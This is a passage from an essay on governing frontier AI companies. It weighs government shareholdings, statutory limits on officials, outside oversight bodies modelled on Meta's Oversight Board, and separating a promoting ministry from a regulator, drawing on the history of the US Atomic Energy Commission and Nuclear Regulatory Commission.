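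A government stake could make the problem worse. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the company's models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* makes the timing look like an attempt to win favour. It may have been one, but OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund in April. Even the appearance of a bargain is harmful, because competitors may conclude they need to offer shares too.

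Supporters of a new law can also cite the Anthropic case. Officials had no statute on frontier AI, so they used old laws on suppliers and exports, and the Commerce Department never published its order. A new law could require officials to state a reason, provide evidence and allow a quick appeal. Critics reply that officials would keep their old powers. That is true unless the new law removes them, and few current proposals would stop a president from using export controls the same way again.

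So the choice depends partly on how legislators write the law. A law that allowed officials to stop a release only after specific test results would leave less room for favouritism than one that let them remove an "unsuitable" chief executive. The record of decisions would show whether the limits worked. If courts often overturned the regulator, or companies on bad terms with the president received more orders for similar conduct, the sceptics would have good evidence. Nobody can make this comparison while the orders and criteria remain secret.

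### Whether pressure helps a cautious board

The leaders of several laboratories said in September 2026 that development was moving too fast and that none of them could slow it alone. A director who wants to delay a model has to explain to investors why a competitor should sell its model first. That argument would be much easier to make if the law made every company wait for the same test. Cautious boards need help if ARI is right that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments over the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented it.

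Directors may stop asking whether a decision is wise once an auditor has told them it is legal. Outside pressure can also push a company to be less cautious, as when the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its limits. Officials who strengthen a board's position may later put pressure on it themselves.

Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions on individual posts, is one of the few examples of binding outside judgment. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and over 300 recommendations. By the board's count, Meta has wholly or partly adopted about 75% of the recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos propose similar bodies for AI companies, with funding that the company cannot withdraw and members it cannot dismiss without cause. By contrast, they say, the trustees who choose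 most of Anthropic's directors serve one-year terms, and the trust's governing agreement is not public.

Yoshino and Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, so they are recommending their own form of oversight. The board's record is also less reassuring on large decisions than on small ones. In January 2025 Meta announced sweeping changes to its rules on speech, and the board complained that the company had acted hastily and outside its normal procedure. An AI company could likewise obey an outside panel on particular releases while its executives decided how fast to develop the next model.

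Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a useful measure, the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could publish that number without revealing technical secrets. If directors challenged management less often after a law took effect, the law would be replacing their judgment.

### Separating the promoter from the regulator

A ministry that seeks investment from AI companies has a reason not to impose new rules on them. Legislators can reduce this conflict of interest by giving the jobs of promoting and regulating the industry to different bodies, as the United States did with nuclear power.

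In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to promote civilian nuclear power as well as regulate its safety. By the early 1970s the commission had lost much of its credibility, partly because some of the government's own reactor experts doubted emergency cooling systems that it defended. Congress abolished it in 1974. From January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected reactors, while a separate agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

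The split did not change attitudes at once. Many of the regulator's staff came from the old commission, and after the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced how they worked. Later critics, by contrast, complained that a regulator with no responsibility for producing electricity had little reason to approve new reactors. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to avoid unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power.

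An AI regulator would probably have the same early trouble, because it would have to hire from the few companies and institutes that understand frontier models. It would also begin with less power than a nuclear regulator, because training a model, unlike running a reactor, doesn't require a licence.

Some connection between helping and inspecting can be useful. Belfield would have an international AI agency do both, following the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects what they do with it. Countries have more reason to accept inspectors who also bring benefits. Britain's AISI similarly gained access to unreleased models by offering expertise that the companies wanted.

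There is a case for separating the body that gives orders to developers from the ministry that tries to attract investment, while letting the scientists who test models work closely with developers. The committee of British MPs that proposed a new regulator alongside AISI had roughly this arrangement in mind. The regulator would still need its own budget and enough experts to question what AISI told it.

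A separate regulator would give less protection if the government owned part of the companies. The finance ministry would then lose money whenever the regulator delayed a profitable model, and ministers who wanted the income could cut the regulator's budget or choose a more lenient head. Sanders's independent commission would keep the shares out of ministers' hands, but it would be expected to protect the public from the same companies that paid it dividends.
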